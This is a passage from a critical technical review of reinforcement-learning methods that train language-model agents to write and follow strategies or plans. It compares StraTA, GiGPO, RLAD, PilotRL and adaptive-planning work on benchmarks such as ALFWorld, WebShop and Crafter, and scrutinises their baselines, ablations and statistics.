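Strategies and actions both have 1 subtracted from their reward for a malformed output and up to 1 for an output longer than 512 tokens. The trainer clips the total to between −1 and 1. GRPO then compares each strategy with the other three for the same task, and each action only with other actions under the same strategy. In the invented example below, a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and all attempts have the same length.

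| Strategy | Successes in 8 | Strategy reward | Strategy advantage | Action advantage in a success | Action advantage in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 | – |
| B | 4 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.51 | – | 0 |

Plain GRPO would compare all 32 attempts together, so every action under strategy D would get an advantage of −0.88, even if D made success impossible. StraTA penalizes the strategy instead, and the actions get no signal from the outcome.

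This split has a drawback when successes are rare. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed whatever the strategy, a group of 32 contains at least one success 81 per cent of the time, but a group of eight does so only 34 per cent of the time. Most groups of eight would therefore contain only failures and could not show which actions work. The strategies can still be compared in such cases, since a single success among the 32 attempts gives the four strategies different rewards.

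### Judging a strategy by its best attempts

Strategies A and B earn the same reward in the example, although A worked every time and B only half the time. Xue and colleagues drop the worst half of the attempts because, early in training, a sound strategy often fails through poor execution. The table shows the resulting expected reward for each success rate, again counting a success as 1.

| True success rate | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
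|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight attempts | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of the best four | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The rule almost doubles the differences among poor strategies, which helps at the start of training when most attempts fail, but it nearly erases the differences among good ones. It also doesn't distinguish a clear strategy carried out badly from a vague one that the agent misreads in half its attempts. This matters in use because the agent writes one strategy and makes one attempt, so an agent with strategy B fails half the time.

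The actual training reward partly breaks the tie, because in ALFWorld and WebShop a success earns less the more steps it takes. A will usually score a little higher than B, since the best four of A's eight successes tend to be quicker than B's only four. But this rewards speed, not reliability, so a strategy with four quick successes and four failures can still score higher than one with eight slower successes.

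Xue and colleagues tested the choice on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Counting only the top tenth of attempts, presumably the single best of eight, gave success rates of 71.0 per cent on ALFWorld and 66.1 on WebShop. Counting the best half gave 88.6 and 73.4, and counting all of them gave 85.0 and 71.3. Using only the best attempt probably does badly because almost any strategy succeeds at least once by chance. A strategy that works a quarter of the time has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. The best half improved much less on the plain average than on the best attempt alone.

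### Choosing dissimilar strategies

Comparing four strategies is of little use if they are all alike, and Xue and colleagues found that the model wrote very similar strategies even at a raised temperature. They therefore have the model write 32 candidates and keep only four. A small embedding model turns each candidate into a vector of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors measures how similar the texts are. The program first keeps the candidate closest to the average of all the vectors. It then compares each remaining candidate with the most similar strategy already kept, adds the one with the lowest similarity, and repeats this until it has four. This method is called *farthest-point sampling*.

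Suppose there are five candidates, the program keeps three, and the vectors have only two dimensions, so an angle describes each one. The average points to about 42°, and C is the nearest candidate.

| Candidate | Angle | Similarity to C | Greatest similarity to C or E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| B | 10° | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| C | 20° | kept first | – |
| D | 80° | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| E | 120° | −0.17 | kept second |

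The program keeps E second because it is the least similar to C. It keeps D third because D has the lowest remaining figure in the last column, 0.77. It discards A and B, which nearly repeat C.

The method compares the wording of the strategies, not what the agent does with them, so it may treat two phrasings of the same plan as very different. The first strategy it keeps is typical of what the model writes, but after that it favours outliers, so a confused or irrelevant candidate has a good chance of being kept. In training, such a candidate uses up eight attempts but does little lasting harm, because its low reward makes the model less likely to write it again.

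### The model as its own judge

The outcome reward treats all the actions in an attempt alike. To separate them, the program shows the model the task, the strategy and the full list of its actions after each attempt. It asks which steps neither followed the strategy nor advanced the task, and each step the model names loses 0.1:

$$\hat R(a_t) = \text{clip}\big(R(\tau) + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[t \text{ flagged}],\, -1,\, 1\big).$$

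The model therefore receives no penalty for a useful step that departs from the strategy, or for a useless step that follows it. If the strategy is to explore the room, almost any movement is consistent with it.

The model being trained is also the judge, which avoids running a second model, but the judge and the agent are then prone to the same mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a step will help, it is likely to take the step and then approve it. The judge's standard also shifts as training changes the model. The judging text earns no reward, so training doesn't directly encourage leniency, though the judge could still become more lenient by accident.

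Xue and colleagues compared the judgments with those of GPT-5.5, a stronger OpenAI model, on 200 attempts at the start of training and 200 after 50 updates. Agreement rose from 72.6 to 90.1 per cent of steps, partly because the agent behaved better. The reported figures imply that GPT-5.5 found fault with about 62 per cent of steps at the start and 31 per cent later, so even a judge that never flagged anything would have raised its agreement from 38 to 69 per cent. But the judge also improved. The share of acceptable steps that it wrongly flagged fell from about 30 to under 10 per cent, and the share of bad steps that it caught rose from 74 to 89 per cent. After 50 updates, about one flag in five was still wrong. The check covers only the first third of training, so it can't rule out later drift.

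GPT-5.5 also checked for attempts that only appeared to follow the strategy. It flagged 1.5 per cent of 200 ALFWorld attempts and 3 per cent of 200 WebShop attempts as suspected cases, but confirmed none.

Xue and colleagues argue that mistaken flags do limited damage because the penalty is small next to the outcome reward. That holds when a group contains both successes and failures. If half the attempts succeed, a flag lowers an action's advantage by about 0.2. But when every attempt under a strategy fails, the flags may be the only source of differences in reward between actions, and GRPO magnifies those differences by dividing by the standard deviation. If the judge flags a third of the steps, the flagged steps get an advantage of −1.41 and the others +0.71, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.01. In these groups, the training signal comes entirely from the model's own judgments, and it makes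 the unflagged steps of failed attempts more likely.

This may explain an odd result on WebShop. Removing the penalty lowered success from 73.4 to 64.6 per cent, but cutting it to a tenth left success at 73.3. Raising it tenfold, to 1, lowered success to 61.8. On ALFWorld, success was 84.5 per cent with the smaller penalty, 87.1 with the larger one and 88.6 with the standard one.

### Results on three benchmarks

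The table gives percentage success rates for ALFWorld and WebShop. SciWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, awards points for partial progress, so its figures are average scores out of 100. All models are from the Qwen2.5 family. PPO is the older algorithm that trains a critic.

| Benchmark | Parameters | GRPO | PPO | GiGPO | StraTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 85.5 ± 2.2 | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 90.7 ± 1.9 |
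| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 79.3 ± 1.5 | 87.4 ± 1.1 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 93.1 ± 0.8 |
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 62.2 ± 1.2 | 52.8 ± 0.2 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 82.5 ± 0.6 |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 71.5 ± 0.7 | 68.9 ± 1.0 | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 84.2 ± 0.3 |
| SciWorld | 7 billion | 41.8 ± 2.2 | 51.4 ± 0.3 | – | 63.5 ± 0.7 |

The comparison with GRPO is the best controlled, because Xue and colleagues trained the GRPO model themselves with the same 32 attempts per task. StraTA beats GRPO by 12.7 points on WebShop and 13.8 on ALFWorld at the larger model size. However, PPO also beats GRPO by 8 to 10 points on ALFWorld without a stated strategy, so GRPO is a weak baseline there.

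GiGPO is a more interesting rival, because it also assigns credit at two levels but uses no strategy. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO collects the different actions that the agent took from that state and compares their later results. Later rewards count for slightly less, so choosing the right product at once scores higher than choosing a wrong one and coming back, which scores higher than never finding it. The trainer adds this comparison to the usual one between whole attempts. The method needs no extra attempts, but it needs states that recur exactly. In ALFWorld, more than 65 per cent of the groups of matching states had at least two members.

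The GiGPO figures in the table come from Feng and colleagues' paper. They trained with eight attempts per task, a quarter as many as StraTA, and used different prompts and a different version of the environment software. GRPO scored 66.1 on WebShop in their setup and 71.5 in Xue and colleagues' setup, so the setup alone may change scores by several points. Feng and colleagues also report better variants of GiGPO. The variant without division by the standard deviation reaches 75.2 on WebShop at 7 billion parameters, which cuts StraTA's lead from 11.4 points to 9.0. The variant with two techniques from DAPO reaches 75.0 at 1.5 billion, which cuts the lead from 17.5 to 7.5. StraTA still leads clearly on WebShop. On ALFWorld, its lead at 7 billion parameters is 2.3 points, or about three tasks if the test set has 140, as the percentages suggest.

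The spreads are also too narrow, apparently because they come from evaluating one trained model three times rather than from three training runs. In one of the ablations, the three results agree exactly on five of the six types of ALFWorld task, which would almost never happen with separate training runs. An outside rerun of StraTA gives some idea of the true variation. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the paper's settings, it scored 86.4 per cent on ALFWorld, according to a model card hosted by FriendliAI, a company that serves AI models. This is 4.3 points below the published figure and no better than GiGPO's 86.7. Success in this run was 44 per cent after 100 updates, 69 after 120 and 85 after 130, so stopping slightly earlier would have given a much lower score.

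On SciWorld, StraTA has the highest overall score but leads in only two of the five categories. It scores 100 at finding the animal with the longest or shortest life and 55.7 at measurement, but only 16.3 at mixing chemicals, where GPT-5.1 scores 69.6. Xue and colleagues also emphasise that StraTA beats the closed models GPT-5.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models all date from 2025 and have long since been overtaken, and the researchers only prompted them, whereas they trained the StraTA agent on each benchmark. Newer small agents have also passed StraTA's ALFWorld score. *Agent G2 alfworld 7b* on Hugging Face lists 98.4 per cent for a model of similar size trained with partial expert solutions.

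### The parts, and a missing control

The component ablation used the 3-billion-parameter model and four tasks per update instead of 16.

| Variant | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies and two-level rewards only | 79.0 ± 2.2 | 64.0 ± 0.4 |
| With dissimilar strategies | 87.9 ± 0.6 | 64.6 ± 0.2 |
| With self-judgment | 81.9 ± 3.2 | 66.7 ± 0.5 |
| With both | 88.6 ± 1.9 | 73.4 ± 1.0 |

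On ALFWorld, choosing dissimilar strategies provides nearly all of the gain. On WebShop, the two additions add 0.6 and 2.7 points separately but 9.4 points together. Xue and colleagues call the effects of the two additions largely orthogonal, which would imply a joint gain of about 3.3 points.

Random variation between training runs could account for much of this. When Xue and colleagues varied the number of candidate strategies, WebShop success was 66.7 per cent with four candidates (no selection), 56.6 with eight, 69.1 with 16 and 73.4 with 32. They describe this as a steady improvement, although success fell by ten points between four and eight candidates. It is hard to see why choosing four strategies from eight would hurt when choosing four from 16 helps. If the drop was due to chance, then chance alone can produce a difference as large as the biggest effect in the ablation table.

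Every variant in these tables uses a strategy. The closest comparison without one is plain GRPO, which does clearly worse than even the simplest version of StraTA in the appendix's ALFWorld training curves. But GRPO also lacks the reward for strategies and the separate comparison of actions within each strategy. Using plain GRPO to train an agent that writes a strategy would show what the text contributes by itself. Like RLAD, StraTA also lacks a test with strategies written for other tasks. Without these controls, the results are stronger evidence for StraTA as a training method than for the idea that a fixed strategy helps an agent act.

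### Running cost

Each task in an update requires 32 candidate strategies and 32 judgments in addition to the actions. If every attempt runs to ALFWorld's limit of 50 steps, these 64 extra calls add 4 per cent to the 1,600 actions. In the FriendliAI rerun, the trained agent needed about 14 steps, which raises the overhead to 14 per cent. Xue and colleagues timed training on ALFWorld and found StraTA only marginally slower than GRPO with the same number of attempts. The overhead could be considerable on short tasks. The printed WebShop purchase took three steps, and at that length there would be 64 extra calls for only 96 actions.

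After training, the agent writes one strategy and judges nothing, so StraTA adds one call per episode and a slightly longer prompt at each step. It adds more computation during training because it needs more attempts. With 16 tasks per update, StraTA needs 512 episodes, compared with 128 for GiGPO as Feng and colleagues trained it.

### A global plan that changes at every step

*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trains an agent to act under a plan for the whole task, but the agent rewrites the remaining steps after every action. Training has three stages. The model first learns to follow plans written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, and earns a reward for actions that match the current step. It then learns to write plans itself, with DeepSeek-V3 scoring their quality. In the last stage, the reward depends only on the result and the format. StraTA trains planning and acting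 together from the start, without separate stages.

The training order made a small difference. On average across three models and six benchmarks, the full sequence scored 69.6, learning to plan before learning to follow scored 68.5, and using all the rewards at once scored 67.3. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 68.5 after PilotRL and 63.6 after ordinary GRPO. The gain was 7.1 points for a Llama model and 2.8 for Qwen3-8B.

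These gains are weak evidence that the plan itself helps. PilotRL received feedback from DeepSeek-V3 on individual actions and plans, while the GRPO baseline received it only on format and results. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the environments and judged whether the agent had succeeded, so the scores aren't comparable with StraTA's, even on ALFWorld. Human reviewers agreed with about 98 per cent of a sample of its judgements, so large scoring errors are unlikely, but Lu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

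Their test without training is more informative about plans because it changes only the prompting. The Qwen2.5 model averaged 41.0 with the usual alternation of reasoning and acting, and 48.7 when asked to write and update a global plan. The gain was 5.7 points for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen3-8B. Writing plans also gives the model more computation per step, which may explain part of the gain.

Lu and colleagues also varied how often the trained Llama agent updated its plan in BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks in a grid world. Success was 68.2 per cent with an update after every step, 62.6 with one every two steps and 53.3 with one every five. This is weak evidence against a fixed strategy, because the agent had trained only with a new plan at every step, and its plans were lists of specific actions, which go out of date much faster than advice to explore the room. An agent trained to update less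 often may do better. On WebShop, the penalties that Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues added to HiPER raised success from 61.4 to 69.3 per cent, with subgoals that lasted about three turns on average. Without the penalties, HiPER replaced a subgoal after a single turn on about 60 per cent of turns. It also kept some subgoals too long. The penalties reduced both faults, so the gain may not come only from fewer updates.

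## Stating a strategy compared with sampling directly

Researchers in this area often conflate three claims: that asking a model for a strategy helps, that training it with strategies helps, and that varying the strategy helps more than making more attempts within the same sampling budget. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
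| Asking for a strategy helps | One model under one token limit, with and without the instruction to write a strategy |
| Training with strategies helps | Two training runs on the same tasks with the same number of attempts, only one of them with strategies |
| Varied strategies use a budget better | One model and one token budget, spent either on several strategies or on repeated direct attempts |

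In RLAD's results on AIME 2025, abstractions lowered the score of the model trained without them but raised the score of the model trained with them.

### The strategy prompt on its own

Szot and colleagues ran the most direct test of asking for a strategy during reinforcement learning. In their coding comparison, plain GRPO performed almost the same with and without the instruction to write one. Both versions had a limit of 2,048 tokens per output. The version with the instruction finished slightly ahead, but this could easily be chance, because it had three runs and the other had only one.

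Without the instruction, the model could still reason in text before writing code. The test therefore compares a labelled strategy with free reasoning and doesn't show what would happen if the model wrote only code.

On average, Strategy-Guided Exploration finished training with a success rate 27 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the next best baseline. This isn't evidence for planning first in itself, because the baselines were also told to do so.

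Tests that change only the prompt have produced conflicting results. Lu and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average by 7.7 points by asking it for a global plan. But *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which covers four models on planning problems of 2 to 30 actions, reports that no prompting strategy or agent design helped reliably. The most expensive approaches cost up to 20 to 30 times more without raising average success. Results depended mainly on the underlying model, and the most common failure was an action the current state didn't allow. A program that blocks such actions would address this failure directly, whereas a longer plan may just contain more of them.

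### Abstractions against more solutions

Qu and colleagues tested the claim about budgets by comparing two ways of generating the same number of solutions on AIME 2025. RLAD wrote n abstractions and n solutions under each, while the DAPO model wrote n² solutions directly. At the setting labelled 16, pass@k was 0.71 for RLAD and 0.65 for the DAPO model. At the setting labelled 256, it was 0.87 for RLAD and 0.82 for the DAPO model.

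The figures 16 and 256 are almost certainly total numbers of solutions, although the text gives them as values of n. The table's columns are 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, which are the squares of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If n were really 256, each model would have generated 65,536 solutions per problem, or nearly two million for the 30 problems, and Qu and colleagues lacked the computing power for much smaller jobs during training. So the first result probably compares four abstractions and four solutions under each with 16 direct solutions, and the second compares 16 abstractions and 16 solutions under each with 256 direct solutions.

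The gap shrinks from six points to five, or from about 1.8 problems to 1.5, though the paper describes it as widening. It does widen as a share of the problems that direct sampling leaves unsolved, from 17 to 28 per cent.

The budget counts only solutions, not the tokens in the abstractions. This omission probably matters little. If an abstraction takes 200 tokens and a solution 10,000, four abstractions add 0.5 per cent to the tokens used by 16 solutions. If the generator also reasons for 5,000 tokens before each abstraction, the increase is 13 per cent. A larger uncertainty is whether solutions get longer or shorter when the solver has an abstraction to read, because equal numbers of solutions could then use different numbers of tokens.

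The choice of baseline may matter more. RLAD and DAPO are separately trained models, although they score nearly the same on a single attempt without abstractions. The paper's evaluation uses a temperature of 0.6, which keeps direct samples similar. Gurung and colleagues found that 1.5 worked best for ordinary sampling on coding problems. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, which could do better than the DAPO model over 256 attempts because, as Yue and colleagues found, training often reduces the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts.

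Even if RLAD beat a stronger baseline, that wouldn't by itself show that variety was the cause. Abstractions also raise its accuracy on a single attempt, and more accurate attempts make at least one success more likely even if they are no more varied. Qu and colleagues give some direct evidence of variety. They turned solutions into vectors and found that two solutions written under different abstractions were less similar than two written without abstractions. But some of that difference may come from solutions repeating the wording of their abstractions.

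The ARC-AGI test has a better control because it uses the same unchanged solver with and without abstractions. The solver solved 26.5 per cent of the puzzles in four attempts with abstractions and 24.7 per cent in 16 attempts without them, so abstractions helped about as much as quadrupling the number of attempts. But Qu and colleagues had trained the abstraction generator on human descriptions of puzzles, so it also supplied knowledge that the solver may have lacked. Szot and colleagues also raised pass@16 for an untrained model by mixing temperatures, which adds no such knowledge. Their result is cleaner evidence that variety alone can help, at least when a program can check every attempt.

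Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k sampled solutions is correct, even if nobody can tell which one it is. Unit tests can identify a working program, but a user with a new mathematics problem usually needs another way to choose, such as taking the most common answer. Qu and colleagues don't report whether RLAD keeps its advantage when a single answer is chosen in such a way.

### What the budget curves can show

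Qu and colleagues also plot RLAD's performance as they shift a fixed budget from solutions to abstractions. With m abstractions and k solutions for each, the budget is C = m × k. In every plot, performance improves as more of the budget goes to abstractions.

Four of the five plots don't hold the amount of sampling fixed. They subtract an offset k₀ of 2, 4, 6 or 8 from the number of solutions per abstraction, so that

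$$m(k-k_0)=C, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad mk = C + mk_0.$$

The total number of solutions, mk, grows with the number of abstractions. With a nominal budget of 64 and an offset of 8, the actual totals are as follows.

| Abstractions | Solutions under each | Solutions after the offset | Total solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 64 | 72 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 96 |
| 16 | 12 | 4 | 192 |
| 64 | 9 | 1 | 576 |

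The last row uses eight times as many solutions as the first but has the same nominal budget. Qu and colleagues use the offset to discount gains that come from small changes between attempts rather than new approaches. But the solver still has to write those attempts, so a user can't rely on the offset to decide how to allocate a real budget.

Only the plot with k₀ = 0 compares equal numbers of solutions, and its upward slope is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose half of all abstractions give the solver a 20 per cent chance of success on a problem and the other half give it none. With 16 solutions under one abstraction, the chance of at least one success is 49 per cent, because half the time the abstraction is useless. The chance rises to 75 per cent with four solutions under each of four abstractions, and to 81 per cent with one solution under each of 16 abstractions.

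The same pattern holds for any set of abstractions that the generator draws independently. Let q be the chance that a solution fails under a given abstraction. If the solver writes N solutions in all, with k under each abstraction, the chance that every one fails is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[q^k]\big)^{N/k}.$$

For fixed N, this can't fall as k rises. Ignoring the compute needed to write the abstractions, spreading the solutions over more of them is therefore never worse on average, even if the abstractions are poor.

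So the plot shows that a solver shouldn't use one abstraction for all its attempts, but it can't show that abstractions beat direct sampling. In the invented example, a solver with no abstractions and a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would also reach 81 per cent after 16 attempts. By the same reasoning, the n-by-n arrangement may understate what RLAD can do, since n² abstractions with one solution each should do at least as well per solution.

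### Giving the abstractions to a stronger solver

Qu and colleagues gave the trained generator's abstractions to o4-mini, allowing 24,000 tokens of output and four attempts per question. Without abstractions, o4-mini scored 80.38 per cent with one attempt and only 84.77 with four, which suggests that it kept failing the same problems. Abstractions helped it solve some of them, raising its score to 85.83 per cent with one attempt, slightly more than with four attempts and no abstractions, and to 90.00 with four.

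The paper doesn't name the benchmark. The scores with abstractions would result from 30 problems with four attempts each, if 103 of the 120 attempts were correct and 27 problems were solved. But the score of 84.77 per cent without abstractions doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, so the two sets of scores may come from different problems or different numbers of attempts. If there were 30 problems, the gain at pass@1 amounts to between one and two problems.

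Qu and colleagues present this as a weak model helping a strong one. But the weak model first learned to write abstractions by imitating o4-mini, so o4-mini might have been able to write some of them itself. Asking o4-mini for its own abstractions would show whether the weak model adds anything.

### How often to plan

Writing a strategy before every action takes time and tokens, and Szot and colleagues suggest that future agents write a new one only when necessary. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) studied that decision in *Learning When to Plan*. Their main test is Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game where the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. The agent reads a text description of its surroundings and can unlock 22 achievements.

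They treat planning as worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If c is everything the agent has in its context, V the expected future reward, p the new plan and p′ the old one, the benefit is

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[V(c,p) - V(c,p')\big].$$

The cost has three parts: the tokens in the plan, the delay, and the instability from changing plans too often. They model the instability as k_noise × f × (1 − Q), where k_noise is a constant, f is how often the agent plans, and Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale up to 1. The harm from frequent planning is therefore small when the plans are good and grows as they get worse. The agent never calculates any of this, and V should already include rewards lost to instability, so the formula is best read as an explanation of why planning more could make an agent perform worse.

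Before any training, they prompted Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters to plan at fixed intervals. In Crafter, planning every four steps scored higher than planning at every step or never. They found a similar pattern in a navigation task, where the agent has to find a path through a partly visible graph. The agent that planned at every step returned to the place it had just left more often than any other, and the agent that never planned also did this often.

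Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of plan make the agent erratic, and that longer contexts may distract it. The second explanation seems weaker because their program removes the old plan whenever the agent writes a new one.

The results support the claim that planning at every step is rarely best, but not their stronger claim that an intermediate "Goldilocks" frequency is a consistent trend across models and tasks. In the navigation task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with frequent plans than with no plan or a single plan near the start. It also did much worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, but partly because it confused the markers around the plan with markers it had learned for its own reasoning. An agent designer could fix that without changing how often the agent plans. In TextWorld, a set of text games, planning helped only moderately and the results were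 noisy.

### Training an agent to decide for itself

Models prompted to plan only when necessary often planned every time or not at all, so Paglieri and colleagues trained models in two stages to choose when to plan.

In the first stage, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model played 1,024 games of Crafter as a teacher. In each game it planned at a fixed interval of 2 to 12 steps, using one of 16 planning prompts, such as a prompt to choose the next subgoal or to plan how to find missing information. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learned to imitate the teacher, writing a plan where the teacher had written one and otherwise only an action. A second copy of the smaller model learned from the same games with the plans removed.

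In the second stage, both copies played the game themselves and learned from its rewards through PPO. A single model decides whether to plan, writes the plan and chooses the action. It keeps its last plan in its context until it writes another. Paglieri and colleagues dropped early penalties for planning too often from the main runs because the penalties had led agents to stop planning altogether.

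| Model | Training | When it plans | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | none | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| | | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| | | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion | imitation | never | 0.286 | 992 |
| | | own choice | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8 billion | reinforcement learning | never | 0.274 | 505 |
| | | own choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8 billion | both | never | 0.298 | 878 |
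| | | own choice | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The score appears to be the share of the 22 achievements unlocked. If so, the fully trained planner unlocked about 8.5 and the copy that never planned about 6.6. The planner also scored slightly higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model did at its best setting, and it used 85 per cent fewer tokens, though it had learned from that model's games. The table gives no spread for any score, so small differences such as 0.387 against 0.379 may be due to chance.

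The larger model's results also qualify the claim that constant planning is harmful. The model scored slightly higher when it planned at every step than when it never planned, but it used 69 times as many tokens.

Without the imitation stage, the small model did worse when given the choice to plan, and wrote more than six times as many tokens as the fully trained planner. RLAD's single model and PTA-GRPO also did badly without enough preparation, so small models probably need good examples of plans before reinforcement learning can improve their planning.

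The comparison between the two fully trained copies is some of the best available evidence that training with strategies helps, because both learned from the same actions. But it probably favours the planner. The teacher chose its actions based on its plans, so some actions may appear arbitrary without them, and the other copy never sees those plans. A fairer comparison would replace that copy with one trained to imitate a teacher that didn't plan, even though that teacher would score a little lower.

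The comparison also doesn't show whether the agent benefits from learning from plans or from writing them during play. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized the agent 0.001 or 0.005 for each planning token in another experiment, it planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that the agent had absorbed the planning into its ordinary choice of actions. If so, plans are useful mainly as training material, and a trained agent can leave many of them out. But many of the plans may never have affected the actions much. Blocking plans in an already trained agent would help distinguish these explanations.

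The trained agent typically kept a plan longer than the interval that suited the larger model. The median distance between plans was 14 steps, up from 12 after imitation alone. GPT-5 mini judged that the agent completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps and had a good reason for replacing 41 per cent. Paglieri and colleagues add these figures, but GPT-5 mini was instructed to count a completed plan as a good reason for a new one, so the two groups may overlap.

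How often the agent learns to plan also depends on the KL penalty. In a separate test, with a weight of 0.05, the agent learned to plan only once, at the start of the game, while weights between 0.1 and 0.2 gave stable results. The settings for the main experiments list 0.05, but the separate test left out the usual gradual increase in the learning rate, which may explain the difference.

### Plans written by a person

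Paglieri and colleagues then replaced the trained agent's plans with their own. In one plan they told it to fight a skeleton and then collect iron, and in another to enter a cave and seal itself in with a stone for the night. Following a longer series of plans, it found iron, placed a crafting table and furnace, made an iron pickaxe and mined a diamond. Mining a diamond counts as completing the game, which no agent managed alone.

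Getting the diamond took about 20 attempts, and there is no success rate to compare with the agent's unaided play. The person could also watch the game and change the plan when something went wrong, which helps more than a good plan written at the start. Still, the result suggests the agent could carry out better plans than it could write. The fully trained planner followed human plans more consistently than the untrained model or the one trained only by imitation, so practice with its own plans seems to have made the planner easier for a person to direct.

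### Replanning when something changes

The models in these Crafter experiments are well behind those of late 2026. More recent work suggests that replanning at every step is often wasteful, though it doesn't settle how often the strongest models should plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares agents that plan one step at a time with agents that plan the whole task and revise the plan only when needed. The tasks were questions that required several searches or lookups in a knowledge base. Step-by-step planning was not consistently more accurate, even on more complex tasks or with unreliable tools, and it used substantially more tokens. However, these tasks are well defined, and planning one step at a time may still be better when the agent has to explore.

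Choosing the right moment to replan can reduce planning even further. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replans only when the partner's behaviour contradicts its prediction. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and received a reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps received 1,490 with 43 replans, and one that used a separate language model to decide when to replan received 1,480 with 119. The rewards are close, so the main benefit is less replanning. This method requires a partner whose behaviour the agent can predict, so an agent working alone would need another sign that its plan no longer fits the situation.

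### What each comparison isolates

The baselines differ so much between methods that the sizes of their gains aren't comparable.

| Method | Tasks | Parameters | Baseline | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy prompt | coding | 4 billion | GRPO without the prompt | a labelled strategy instead of free reasoning |
| Strategy-Guided Exploration | coding, phone apps, household tasks, simulated apps | 3 to 8 billion | GRPO with the strategy prompt | mixed temperatures and reflection |
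| RLAD, one attempt | competition mathematics | 1.7 billion | DAPO without abstractions | the whole method, perhaps including the order of the problems |
| RLAD, equal numbers of solutions | AIME 2025 | 1.7 billion | DAPO without abstractions | abstractions and RLAD training together |
| RLAD's abstractions with o4-mini | unnamed | not public | o4-mini alone | added advice, for a solver that RLAD didn't train |
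| PTA-GRPO | mathematics | 7 billion | the same method without the plan reward | rewarding good plans |
| StraTA | household tasks, shopping | 1.5 and 7 billion | GRPO with the same number of attempts | the whole method, including its two-level rewards |
| Planning at fixed intervals | Crafter, graph navigation | 70 billion | the same model without plans | planning frequency, along with the extra tokens |
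| Learned planning | Crafter | 8 billion | the same training with the plans removed | plans in training and in play together |

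## Whether the actions follow the stated strategy

An agent can write a strategy and succeed at the task without the strategy having helped. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which an ALFWorld agent had to put a clean mug in a coffee machine. Its plan had six steps: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in. The agent did all six in that order, with one extra stop at a second countertop. But any agent that succeeds has to find the mug before cleaning it and clean it before delivering it, so this one would probably have done the same without a plan.

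Three properties are easy to confuse here:

- **Plan quality** is how well the plan suits the task.
- **Adherence** is how far the actions carry out the plan, whether or not it is a good one.
- **Causal use** means that a different plan would have led to different actions.

In the earlier notation, with o for what the agent observes, s for its plan and a for its action, the agent makes causal use of the plan if

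$$\pi(a \mid s, o) \neq \pi(a \mid s', o)$$

for some other plan s′. Someone can judge quality by reading the plan, and adherence by comparing the plan with the actions. Causal use takes an experiment, in which the researcher changes or removes the plan, keeps everything else fixed and checks whether the actions change. The mug run shows a good plan and full adherence, but it provides no evidence of causal use.

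### How often agents keep to a declared plan

Oota and colleagues tested three recent models on ALFWorld, on real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and on two sets of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. Each model wrote a plan, which stayed in the prompt while the model acted one step at a time. A program then matched the steps of the plan to the actions. A run counted as following the plan only if every step the program could check appeared in the planned order, though other actions could come in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

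| Model | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 23.7 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 21.5 | 28.2 | 12.1 | 61.4 |

The agents kept the declared order in 12 to 45 per cent of runs on three benchmarks and in 42 to 68 per cent on WebArena. The paper's summary gives the lowest figure as 22 per cent, which leaves out Gemma's lower result on SWE-bench.

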